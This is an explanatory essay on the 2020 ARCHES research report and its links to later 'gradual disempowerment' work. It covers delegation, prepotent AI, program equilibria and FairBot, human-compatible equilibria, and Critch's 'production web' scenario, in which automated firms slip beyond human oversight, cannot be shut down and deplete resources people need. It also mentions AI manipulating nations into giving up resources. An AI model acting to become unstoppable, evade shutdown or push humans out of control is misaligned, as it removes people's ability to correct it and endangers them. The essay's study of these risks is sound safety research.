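# The ARCHES proposals of 2020 for many people and many AI systems, and the gradual-disempowerment research of 2025

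## What ARCHES said about many people and many AI systems

Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES) at the end of May 2020. The report sets out 29 directions for technical research that might help prevent AI from causing human extinction. The last four concern situations in which many people and institutions rely on many AI systems at once, which earlier technical work on AI safety had given little attention. Two of these, "social contract learning" and "human-compatible equilibria", describe problems similar to those in the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argued that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by machines. The later work may have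 grown out of the ARCHES proposals or reached similar problems independently.

Critch and Krueger use "existential safety" to mean the survival of the human species. They exclude futures in which people survive but live badly, because people agree more readily on what extinction is than on what would be equally terrible. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 podcast interview, Critch said he wanted people to read the paper's hundred pages on the assumption that AI could cause extinction, whether they put the chance at 1 per cent or at 30. He resisted the word "agenda" and called ARCHES "a view rather than a plan", a survey of research areas and of how progress in one affects another. When his interviewer, Lucas Perry, read out a line in which ARCHES invites readers to treat it as an agenda, Critch conceded the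 point. He meant to pursue only some of the 29 directions himself, and nobody had undertaken to carry out all of them.

### Delegation

Critch and Krueger describe every relation between humans and AI as *delegation*, in which people who want something done hand the task to one or more AI systems. They prefer this word to "alignment", the usual name for the problem of making an AI system behave in accordance with someone's values. The meaning of "aligned" is fairly clear for one person and one system, but much less clear when several people disagree. With several systems, it could mean that each system serves its own owner or that all of them together produce an acceptable result. Speaking of delegation also treats humans as the ones who act, so the argument does not depend on attributing beliefs or wishes to machines.

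A hypothetical case from the Future of Life Institute interview shows what the word means. In it, Microsoft pays OpenAI for a language model that summarises ten thousand customer emails a day. The customers are responsible for what they ask, OpenAI for the summary, and Microsoft for what its developers do next, but no one is responsible for the whole process.

ARCHES classifies such arrangements by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, with the humans listed first. Critch began using these labels in an AI safety course he taught at Berkeley in 2018, after noticing that his students switched between scenarios without saying which one they meant.

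| Category | Who delegates to what | Illustration | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One stakeholder to one AI system | A chief executive briefing one employee (an analogy) | 1–12 |
| Single/multi | One stakeholder to several AI systems | A company running a fleet of systems for one purpose | 13–20 |
| Multi/single | Several stakeholders to one AI system | A committee overseeing one powerful system | 21–25 |
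| Multi/multi | Several stakeholders to several AI systems | Self-driving cars, each with its own passenger, sharing a road | 26–29 |

The table simplifies how ARCHES counts people and AI systems. A "single human stakeholder" can be a company or a government if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, though Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution qualifies. AI systems count as several when they run on separate physical or virtual machines and exchange little information compared with what passes inside each. One can still regard all the self-driving cars in the world as one large system with many makers, and Critch said he deliberately switched between the two views.

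Three human capacities apply to all four categories. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain hold of the situation when the other two have failed. If Alice delegates to Bob, comprehension carries information from Bob to Alice, and instruction carries it from Alice to Bob. Alice needs control when talking to Bob no longer helps and she must take the job back. Critch and Krueger treat pulling the plug as a special case because it overrides every other instruction, though they partly accept that it is an instruction itself.

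Each capacity becomes harder to define as the number of people and AI systems grows. It is unclear whether a committee understands a system when every member does, or only when the members can also hold a productive meeting about it. If one company needs to understand another company's system, it is also unclear how much it may look at without invading the owner's privacy. A shutdown procedure that is safe for one AI system may be dangerous when everyone uses it at once, just as a hospital can cope when one doctor stays home sick but not when all of them do on the same day.

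### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger introduce the term *prepotent* to describe AI systems that could threaten humanity. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through agriculture and industry, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone alive agreed that it should end. Altering the course of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

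The second condition excludes systems that are transformative but that people could still stop. In the interview, Critch gave the example of an AI door-to-door salesman that covers the world's roofs with cheap solar panels. The system is transformative because fossil fuels lose their importance and relations between states shift, but people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door.

ARCHES names three capabilities that might make AI prepotent: doing science and engineering without human help, replicating faster than people can respond, and manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. An AI could have any of these without surpassing humans at everything.

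Critch and Krueger argue that prepotence could lead to human extinction because people are fragile. We need a narrow range of temperatures, a particular atmosphere, water and complex food, while machines can already operate under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore kill us, and an unstoppable change probably would too if nobody had taken care to make it survivable. The argument is weakest in moving from "most possible changes" to "probably this one", since engineers do not pick their designs at random from everything that is possible. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this and say that coordinated effort would lower the danger, but they decline to estimate by how much.

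ARCHES defines an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their owners cooperate. Under this definition, a group of fairly ordinary systems with different owners can be prepotent together, meaning that humanity cannot stop them, even if no single system is prepotent and nobody built the group as a whole.

### From one of each to many of each

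Critch and Krueger wrote that most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had concentrated on a single person and a single AI system. Their *multiplicity thesis* is that soon after someone works out how one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other parties will probably have incentives to share control of the system or to copy what it can do.

Two of the four pathways increase the number of stakeholders. Outsiders will want to own or share control of anything with so much potential for impact. The creators may also fall out because they never settled what to do with a powerful system, perhaps because they doubted that they would succeed in building one. Higher stakes can also split a team that had previously acted as one. The other two pathways increase the number of systems. The creators can make money by duplicating their system and selling the copies, and rival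 research groups that see what it can do have commercial and intellectual reasons to reproduce it.

This thesis about incentives is modest and would be hard to deny. It does not strictly imply that many systems will exist, because the first developer could try to prevent others from being built. Critch acknowledged in the interview that some people therefore want the first system to be powerful enough to block all others. He granted the logic but called the plan politically crazy, because it would alienate everyone whose cooperation is needed, and because a team large enough to build such a system would probably include people who object to taking over the world.

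A more serious doubt is whether having many people and many AI systems creates problems that need technical research in advance. Societies might cope by ordinary means once there were AI systems that worked well for one person each. The optimistic case in ARCHES rests on past successes at coordination. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which bans the production of CFCs, in 1987, fourteen years after the discovery that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy, has maintained the internet's protocols through what its members call "rough consensus and running code".

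ARCHES begins its pessimistic case with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to cause one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. Critch and Krueger add the example of the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind the machine gun and mustard gas, and a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase. Giving a large part of the population a very capable AI system could unsettle society in a similar way.

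These examples don't settle the matter. Fourteen years from discovery to treaty is reassuring only if there is as much time to respond to AI. The flash crash shows that competing algorithms can surprise their owners, but not that they can cause human extinction. Critch and Krueger offer what they call a value judgement, not a forecast. Under the name *multi/multi preparedness*, they argue that it is wise to think in technical detail about the problems of many-to-many delegation, and about possible solutions, before the world becomes unstable enough to need them. They remark that pessimism is most useful when it helps prevent what it predicts.

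One can accept all this and still want to solve the one-to-one case first. Critch called that a reasonable position and compared it to studying clay before deciding whether to build a house out of it. ARCHES likewise grants that research on one person and one system should help research on many of each. But deployment can make the many-to-many problem harder, because a breakthrough in one-to-one delegation leads to products for many different customers, and those products then interact in ways nobody designed. In the interview, Critch argued that companies cannot sell a powerful system until it does what the buyer wants, so the technology will leave the laboratory as soon as one-to-one delegation works, leaving no time to prepare. He expected industry to do some many-to-many research of its own, but for profit rather than human survival. His argument assumes that researchers can say something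 useful about many-to-many delegation before they know what the one-to-one systems will look like, and only attempting such research could show whether they can.

This line of thought was new to some readers. In an October 2020 blog post, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, jbkjr admitted having assumed that solving alignment would prevent a catastrophe, and could not recall anyone raising the issue on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss such problems. One blogger's memory is weak evidence about a field, but Critch and Krueger also compared ARCHES with five earlier research agendas and found that four did not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders.

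### Directions 26 to 29

ARCHES argues strongly for work on many people and many AI systems (the multi/multi category), but it lists only four research directions there, compared with twelve for one person and one system.

- **Direction 26, capacity oversight criteria**, is about working out what resources a group would need to build prepotent AI, so that outsiders know which developers to register and audit.
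- **Direction 27, social contract learning**, is about enabling AI systems to respect the terms, often unwritten, on which people and institutions live together.
- **Direction 28, reimplementation security**, is about keeping any one party from modifying or rebuilding an AI system in ways that endanger everyone's joint arrangement.
- **Direction 29, human-compatible equilibria**, is about finding stable arrangements between humans and AI systems in which nobody gains by replacing the human.

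The first direction belongs to comprehension, the second to instruction and the last two to control. Critch and Krueger do not claim that these directions cover the whole category. They introduce social contract learning as "just a single illustrative example" of the many new problems that instruction raises when several people and several systems are involved. For control of several systems by one person, they list problems but leave the research directions to the reader. The category is therefore best read as a sketch. A researcher could work within it without pursuing any of the four directions, for example by studying how two AI systems with different owners might reach a bargain.

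### Telling uptake from coincidence

ARCHES offered a sketch that is easy to agree with, which makes its influence hard to trace. Later authors could arrive at the same problems through economics, political theory, or watching companies deploy AI, and Critch and Krueger themselves borrowed from game theory and social contract theory. Four tests help to sort the cases: whether a later work cites the 2020 research direction, states the same problem, uses the method Critch and Krueger proposed, or shares an author with ARCHES.

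The answers support one of three verdicts about a later work. It has *picked up* a direction if it builds on the 2020 text. It has *reinvented* the direction if it restates the same problem without using that text. It is *parallel* if it comes from a separate tradition, often older than ARCHES, that deals with similar matters.

A citation alone is weak evidence that ARCHES influenced a later work. ARCHES contains 29 directions, a new term, a classification of risks and a long argument about extinction. An author may cite it for any of these, or in a list of references showing that other people worry about AI too, without having considered the last four directions. It matters more whether the later work's problem or method would be different if ARCHES had never appeared. Shared authorship is the hardest sign to interpret, because someone who helped write the 2020 text can carry an idea forward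 for years without citing it, but can also return to an old concern with new colleagues and tools and draw on almost nothing from the earlier formulation.

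## The two directions in technical detail, 2020

Critch and Krueger spent about two pages on each of the two directions, human-compatible equilibria and social contract learning. For each, they gave an analogy from human life, a reason it might matter for extinction, suggestions for where to start, and a warning about side effects. They also proposed a definition and a first project for human-compatible equilibria. For social contract learning, they suggested a test bed but included no mathematics.

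### Social contract learning

Social contract theory, the tradition in political philosophy that includes Rousseau, holds that people's moral and political obligations depend on an agreement to form a society. Critch and Krueger count states, businesses and human civilisation as a whole among the parties, and say an AI system would have to learn the unwritten terms.

In the paper's example, Alice, who works for Alphacorp, is on a date with Bob, who works for Betacorp. Alice knowingly gives Bob the chance to sell Betacorp's widgets to Alphacorp at an exorbitant price. Neither has read the laws that govern their companies. Betacorp's shareholders would profit from the sale, yet Bob might turn it down because he thinks Alice should represent her employer more professionally. The law protects Alphacorp's right to dismiss Alice for acting in bad faith, but that doesn't explain why Bob, who owes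 Alphacorp nothing, should care. He has learned to respect a certain order in business dealings and doesn't want to help break it.

An AI system that took Bob's place and served only Betacorp's profits would accept the deal. It could do exactly what Betacorp wanted and still damage an arrangement both companies rely on, so making it more obedient would not help.

Critch and Krueger connect overpriced widgets to human extinction by treating extinction as an extreme disruption of social order, which people might prevent entirely if they also avoided less extreme disruptions. This is plausible for catastrophes that begin with a visible breach, such as a developer ignoring rules that its competitors follow, but less convincing for a decline in which every step is acceptable. A business owner who hands her work to a contractor breaks no unwritten rule, and neither does the contractor. An AI system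 that had learned the social contract faithfully would have no grounds to refuse the job, even if millions of such decisions together left people with little to do. A system that learned to preserve the existing order could also preserve its faults.

Critch and Krueger took the phrase "algorithmic social contract" from a 2018 paper by Iyad Rahwan. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) summarises his proposal, in which stakeholders vote and negotiate over an algorithm's trade-offs, such as whether self-driving cars should have a feature that makes pedestrians safer but passengers less safe. Rahwan wanted people to settle the terms openly and then hold the system and its developers to them. Social contract learning instead requires the system to infer terms that nobody has stated.

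Critch and Krueger proposed self-driving cars as the place to study this. When two cars meet, four parties are involved, because each car has a passenger. Each car must respect the other vehicle while protecting its own passenger well enough to keep them as a customer. With more cars on the road, manufacturers must also keep them from collectively causing traffic jams. Researchers could build on existing work on training cars to imitate human drivers and on how drivers signal to each other through how their cars move.

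Road traffic depends on both written law and a great deal of unwritten courtesy, and some failures are easy to see. But the proposal stopped short of an experiment because it lacked things that machine-learning researchers normally need. It had no formal objective to specify what a car should do when its passenger's interests conflict with everyone else's expectations. It also had no dataset, since recordings of traffic show what drivers do, including things that other drivers resent, but don't mark which manoeuvres broke a shared understanding.

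It also had no measure of success. Collisions and delays are easy to count, but a fleet of cars could reduce both by driving through quiet residential streets, and the residents might well consider that a breach of the terms. Bob's case would be even harder to measure, because his respect for the norm means a sale doesn't happen, and companies rarely record sales that didn't happen.

The side effects that Critch and Krueger list for this direction come from moving too quickly. Manufacturers might put many cars on the road before anyone understands how they interact, which could cause accidents or large traffic jams. Even if the industry avoided this, developers might apply methods that worked for cars to areas where those methods are not good enough.

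### Human-compatible equilibria

The other direction begins with a small business owner, also called Alice, who starts a blog to attract clients. She learns that many of her competitors pay specialist firms to write blogs that rank highly in Google's search results. At first she hires a firm to decide only the layout. When she falls too far behind in the rankings, she lets it choose her headlines too. Eventually the firm writes entire posts in her name, imitating those of more successful companies. Critch and Krueger describe this as a disequilibrium between Alice and Google, in which Alice could not keep her role as a blog writer.

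Nobody set out to remove Alice, and each step may have been good for her business, but she lost her role. The worry is that if the same thing happened across the economy, people would lose their place in it and later the abilities they no longer used.

Critch and Krueger give three reasons why a human might not last in a role. The human may be too slow compared with software, or may make worse decisions. Others may also trust a person less than a machine, because a computer can produce a record of its internal processes and people cannot open their minds to inspection in the same way. Even someone fast, competent and honest could therefore do worse than a machine wherever success depends on trust.

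A game trivially guarantees a place for humans if the other player asks "Are you human?" and rewards only those who pass the check. Critch and Krueger ask whether this is the only kind of game in which a human is irreplaceable in practice, and they use game theory to make the question precise.

### Programs that read each other

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. One common choice of payoffs is as follows, with the row player's listed first.

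| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

The result changes if the players submit computer programs that can read each other before they act. In a *program equilibrium*, neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Let U₁(P, Q) and U₂(P, Q) be the two players' payoffs when the first submits program P and the second submits program Q. P and Q are in program equilibrium if U₁(P, Q) ≥ U₁(P′, Q) for every alternative program P′, and U₂(P, Q) ≥ U₂(P, Q′) for every alternative Q′. This is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which people choose programs. Critch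 and Krueger stress that when a Nash equilibrium fails, someone has a reason to change their strategy, whereas when a program equilibrium fails, someone has a reason to replace the whole agent, as happened to Alice.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defined the concept and showed that it allows cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. His program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

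This program is too fragile to be of much use between humans and machines. A person could never pass the test, and two versions of the program will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment or if one is written in Python and the other in C++.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more tolerant program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. It doesn't matter how the opponent's code is written. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with one that defects.

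When FairBot meets FairBot, both programs cooperate. This result is less obvious, because each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate. Each proof seems to depend on the other, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch says that he got this wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked.

The explanation is a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove the statement "if p has a proof, then p is true" can also prove p itself. Logicians write □p for "p has a proof", so they write the whole statement as □p → p.

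Now let p be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. Each program is written to cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will, and a proof of p would include that. So if p has a proof, p is true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove p. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

This reasoning is valid, though it looks circular. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) explain it in words in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They construct a sentence that says, roughly, "if the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate". Verifying the sentence would let the programs verify that they will cooperate, which would make them cooperate, so the sentence is true. This argument itself verifies the sentence, so the programs cooperate. The same logic can also produce conflict. Two programs that cooperate *unless*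 they find a proof of defection will prove that they are going to defect, and then do so, even though such programs seem more generous than FairBot.

The FairBots of 2014 could search through proofs of any length, which no physical computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs with a limited number of characters. Two FairBots that search only proofs within such a limit still cooperate if the limit is large enough. Many pairs of different programs also cooperate, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will. ARCHES relies on the version of the paper published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

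Critch and Krueger took the result to show that players with different goals can cooperate without being copies of each other, if they are transparent enough to each other. Every player in the theorem is a program with readable code, so the result does not show that a human can be one of those players.

### Putting a human into the definition

Critch and Krueger deal with this by modelling the human as a program. Their informal definition of a human-compatible equilibrium is a triple (H, P, Q), in which H is a human being, Q is an AI system, and P is a program that represents how the human makes decisions. The triple must meet two conditions in a given game:

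- P and Q are in program equilibrium.
- P played against Q is an excellent predictor of H played against Q.

If both hold, they give some assurance that the relationship between H and Q is stable. The strength of that assurance depends on how far people and Q are willing to rely on P as a model of H.

Critch and Krueger expected P to come from cognitive science, as a probabilistic program that makes choices with certain probabilities, as people do. Researchers had already written probabilistic programs that reason about each other by running simplified copies of one another. If the programs could call each other without restriction, they would do so endlessly and run out of memory, an error known as a stack overflow. Critch and Krueger suggested using the structure of Löb's theorem to avoid this, and named a "stack overflow resistant human-compatible program equilibrium" as the natural next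 step. Models of humans would stand in for real people in early experiments. Later, AI systems might use such models to judge how cooperative the people around them were, so that a machine economy would not exclude people merely because they cannot prove mathematically that they are trustworthy.

This proposal is far more specific than anything in social contract learning, and a graduate student could have started on it the next day. But Critch and Krueger warn that a better understanding of equilibria in general could help people build networks of AI systems that work very stably with one another but poorly with humans. In discussing a related research direction, on programs that can read each other, they also warn that methods for coordination among AI systems could push people out of productive work if methods that include humans do not keep pace. The risk is considerable because only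 the part of the theory about machines already worked in 2020.

### A worked example

The payoffs in the table above can illustrate how a human could lose their role through poor readability alone. The figures do not come from ARCHES. Suppose each side submits a program that cooperates only with a player it recognises as a cooperator. If recognition always succeeds, both sides earn 3.

Now a person takes over one side. The person is just as cooperative as the program was, but the machine can verify this only 80 per cent of the time and defects whenever it can't. The human side earns 3 when verification succeeds and 0 when it fails:

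0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4

Whoever decides who fills the role, whether an employer or the person herself, could replace the human with a readable program and earn 3 again, a gain of 0.6 per round. A payment of at least 0.6 per round that only humans can receive removes this incentive. At exactly 0.6, the two options are equally good, which is all the definition requires.

The calculation assumes that the human costs no more than the program and plays just as fast and as well. It also assumes that the machine can always verify the replacement program, that it never mistakes a defector for a cooperator, and that the human receives the payment whether or not verification succeeds. If the human received it only after successful verification, the payment would have to be 0.75.

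The person must also be able to read the machine's program but can't foresee whether verification will succeed in a particular round, which is why they keep cooperating and sometimes earn 0. Reading the program protects them, because if they cooperated without looking, the machine's owner would have an incentive to submit a program that always defects and earns 5. Critch and Krueger thought that the engineers who build an AI system would probably be able to see its code. Customers and employees usually can't, and even people who can see the code of a large neural network may not understand what it will do.

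The 80 per cent figure is invented, but the idea that people are partly readable appears in existing research. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) explains cooperation in experiments by supposing that people expect their intentions to show through "tells and leaks". In simulations reported in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), programs also cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

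The machine's side benefits from the human's opacity. It earns 3 when verification succeeds and 5 when it fails, an average of 3.4, which is more than it would earn from a readable program. Its owner therefore has no reason to improve the machine's ability to recognise honest people, since a success rate of only 50 per cent would raise the average to 4. The human side has to protect itself by refusing to cooperate with programs whose verification fails too often.

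It is also unclear who would fund the payment. A human and a machine earn 5.8 together, compared with 6 for two readable programs. If the machine's owner paid the 0.6, they would keep only 2.8 and would prefer a readable program as a partner. Somebody with another reason to keep humans in the role would have to pay, or a law would have to require it.

Better verification would reduce the payment. At 95 per cent, replacing the human gains only 0.15. But people can become easier to verify only by giving up some privacy, and the payoffs do not include that loss. Better verification also does not affect the other two reasons for replacement. If the program could play two rounds in the time the human needs for one, it would earn 6 while the human earned 2.4, and the payment would have to rise to 3.6.

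### How good must the model of the human be?

The definition requires P to predict H only against Q, the machine that the human actually faces. This is enough to work out what the human side earns now, but not whether the machine's owner would gain by replacing Q, because that depends on how the human would behave towards the replacement.

Suppose P and Q are both FairBots, and H is a trusting person who cooperates with everyone. P and Q cooperate and are in program equilibrium. H also cooperates with Q, so P predicts H perfectly and the triple meets the definition. But if Q's owner replaces Q with a program that always defects, H will still cooperate, and the owner's payoff will rise from 3 to 5. H was open to this exploitation from the start, even though P and Q were in equilibrium.

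This can happen without a malicious owner. Barasz and colleagues designed a program called PrudentBot that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against anyone who cooperates unconditionally. They considered it an improvement on FairBot, which gives up an available gain by cooperating with a player who would have cooperated anyway. A sound definition would therefore need P to predict how H responds to every machine that an owner might plausibly submit, including machines that nobody has built yet, and cognitive science is a long way from making such predictions possible.

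People are also inconsistent, so even a good model of them can only give probabilities for what they will do. Critch and colleagues extended the cooperation result to programs that cooperate with probability q once they can prove that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. Their theorem guarantees mutual cooperation with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98 per cent when q is 0.99 but only 60 per cent when q is 0.8.

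A very accurate model creates a different difficulty, because P is itself a program that can do what the human does. If P behaves exactly like the human, the employer loses nothing by running P instead, and any saving on wages is a reason to switch. The definition counts a tie as stable, but in practice a tie is enough for replacement to begin. A payment reserved for humans would break the tie in the human's favour, but Q would then treat P and H differently, so P would no longer predict well how H fares against Q. Having Q treat P as human within the model could repair the definition, but the human's place would then depend on the "Are you human?" check that Critch and Krueger had called trivial.

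### From two players to an economy

The definition covers one human and one machine, although the direction belongs to the category of many people and many AI systems. It does not fit the story that introduces it, because a two-player game leaves out Alice's competitors. Their decisions to hire specialists pushed her down the rankings and made her own writing unprofitable. Otherwise, she and Google might have continued as they were. The definition also assumes that the two players cannot leave each other, whereas a company in a real market can drop a satisfactory human supplier because a machine has made a better offer.

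In the same paper, Tennenholtz extended program equilibrium to any number of players. Everyone submits the same program, and if one player deviates, all the others punish that player. He proved that such arrangements can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what they could secure if all the others acted to hold their payoff down. This result is powerful but gives humans little assurance of a good outcome, because some of the stable outcomes leave people with only that minimum. The proof also relies on comparing the texts of programs, which rules out human players.

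Other methods become harder to use as the number of players grows. Two programs can simulate each other without going on forever if each has a small chance of cooperating instead of running another simulation. With three players, each simulation may start two more, so the number of simulations keeps growing unless the chance of stopping is high enough, a problem that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares to a hydra.

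A better model of an economy would follow a population of programs and people over time, with successful types spreading and unsuccessful ones disappearing. Critch and Krueger mention population equilibria when they introduce the direction, but their definition does not include them. Two years later, Critch and colleagues still listed an open problem about when a population containing programs like FairBot would evolve until all its members rewarded easily verified cooperation. Such a population might be very cooperative and still treat people badly, because these programs do not reward players whose good intentions they cannot confirm.

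## The risk argument develops and is disputed, 2020 to 2024

After ARCHES, Critch had to explain why problems among many people and many AI systems would remain once companies could make each system do what its customer wanted. He gave his reasons in the 2020 interview and two long blog posts. Other researchers disputed his reasons in the comments, where the disagreement became more precise than it had been in ARCHES.

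### What companies would solve for themselves

In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch sorted research problems by whether a company could profit from solving them. He thought Uber and Google would not release products without checking that they keep working when conditions change, so people worried about extinction had little to add to that work. He thought the same about aligning one AI system with one customer, because businesses pay for software that gives people what they want. Tools for seeing inside an AI system were not yet profitable, but he expected high demand within ten years for engineers who could build them.

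That left problems that are both hard and unprofitable, such as getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate. A country can make Uber's and Waymo's self-driving cars follow common rules before it lets them on its roads, but no regulator can do this for the whole world. Critch thought extinction was most likely to come through externalities, the harms that people impose on others while acting for their own benefit. For example, someone who drives to work arrives on time but bears almost none of the harm from the exhaust.

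Critch compared this to a patient who sees a specialist and gets a large bill because nobody had asked the insurer to authorise the visit. The patient, the doctor and the office staff could each have checked, and none of them wanted this outcome. Critch thought a failure of this kind could kill humanity. The comparison shows how a harm can happen when preventing it is nobody's job. But people who could prevent extinction would have far more reason to act if they saw it coming, because they would die too, whereas a surprise bill costs the office staff nothing.

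### Rating the research areas

In November 2020, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* gave each of ten established fields two scores out of ten, one for how much new contributions would help humanity survive and one for how neglected the field was. Critch called the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect predicted for 2030 |
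|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changing conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-making agents) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (several AI systems learning together by trial and error) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability (making an AI system's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
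| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences into one decision) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning, an important part of alignment research, shares the lowest score for helpfulness on Critch's list. He argued that progress in alignment would mainly let companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties. Interpretability and accountability, the only field he placed in the multi/multi category, share the highest score. He expected companies to take up interpretability because they would need it to develop their products, but he expected accountability to remain fairly neglected in 2030. Neglect is only loosely related to the number of people involved, however, since the most neglected field on his list is agent foundations, which he classified as involving no human stakeholders.

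Critch thought computer scientists could help most by preparing for "governance demands", his term for social and political pressure on AI companies to produce or avoid certain effects. A company can easily dismiss a demand as unrealistic if a technique for meeting it is ten years away, but less easily if researchers have already published one.

Critch gave the idea of a social contract for AI a political purpose. He used Rahwan's phrase "algorithmic social contract" for any broadly acceptable principles that people expect algorithms to obey. He predicted that once AI that reliably serves its user was widespread, events would move too fast for humans to monitor, so algorithms would have to help govern other algorithms. He looked mainly to computational social choice for the principles they should apply. ARCHES had wanted AI systems to learn the contract's unwritten terms, but Critch was now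 asking researchers to help express them mathematically. This was closer to Rahwan's proposal, but it did not bring social contract learning any nearer to a working method.

Critch also applied the worry behind human-compatible equilibria to research on multi-agent reinforcement learning. He warned that humans could become "gradually disenfranchised" and perhaps give way entirely to machines that cooperate better and faster. The wording resembles the title of the 2025 paper, which appeared four years later. Critch did not propose a way to keep humans among those who cooperate.

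Several researchers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper and was a leading advocate of alignment research, pointed out that firms and governments could use the same alignment techniques as individuals, and that AI systems representing people could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that better institutions were very important but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to design them.

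A commenter called Nisan used Critch's argument about governance demands to defend alignment research. Nisan argued that companies might release badly aligned systems whatever researchers did, and that better techniques would give governments something specific to require. Rohin Shah, who wrote a research digest, the *Alignment Newsletter*, added that most demands would be vague. If a government requires an AI system to be fair, someone must turn "fair" into a training signal, which is close to what preference learning does. These objections weaken the case for rating the field at one out of ten, because they rely only on Critch's own account of how research helps.

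In a 2021 reply, Critch said that giving everyone a more obedient AI system increases each person's power to act without making society any healthier. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve it, which would require them to be transparent and recognisably fair and beneficial. He did not say how to measure whether a system has these properties. His aim is close to that of social contract learning.

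### The production web

In March 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It gave several concrete stories of how humanity might die out, which the November post had lacked. He called the first one the production web.

The scenario starts with software that helps managers run their companies. The software can soon do almost all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate faster than the others and begin to trade among themselves. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and factories whose robots can make almost anything, so together they can operate without any outside company. One of these firms then develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines replace the human workers at most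 of these companies, who leave with generous payments.

For a while, people benefit. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because antitrust law mainly addresses harm to consumers. The companies stop using human-run banks because they are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would have audited. Even board members can't tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely keep it content. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

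Critch then retold the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories in the second year.

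He called the common element a *robust agent-agnostic process*. Such a process tends to continue even if someone disrupts one participant, and does not depend on which participant carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than keeping one person away. In the production web, competition keeps the process going because it rewards whoever automates next and eliminates slower producers, including humans.

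Critch wanted to give every AI system and company a strong preference against human extinction, and also to reduce the competitive pressure. He said that researchers still had to work out how much pressure is tolerable in any given industry.

The different versions illustrate the idea, but they can't show that a real process would be so robust, because Critch chose the same ending each time and kept the competition strong throughout. One admirer of the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation.

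The story also includes the competitors that the two-player definition of a human-compatible equilibrium left out. But Critch did not model it as a game with payoffs and a condition under which humans keep their place. He described the task as mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested choices lead to good results. He deliberately focused on the problem before its solution.

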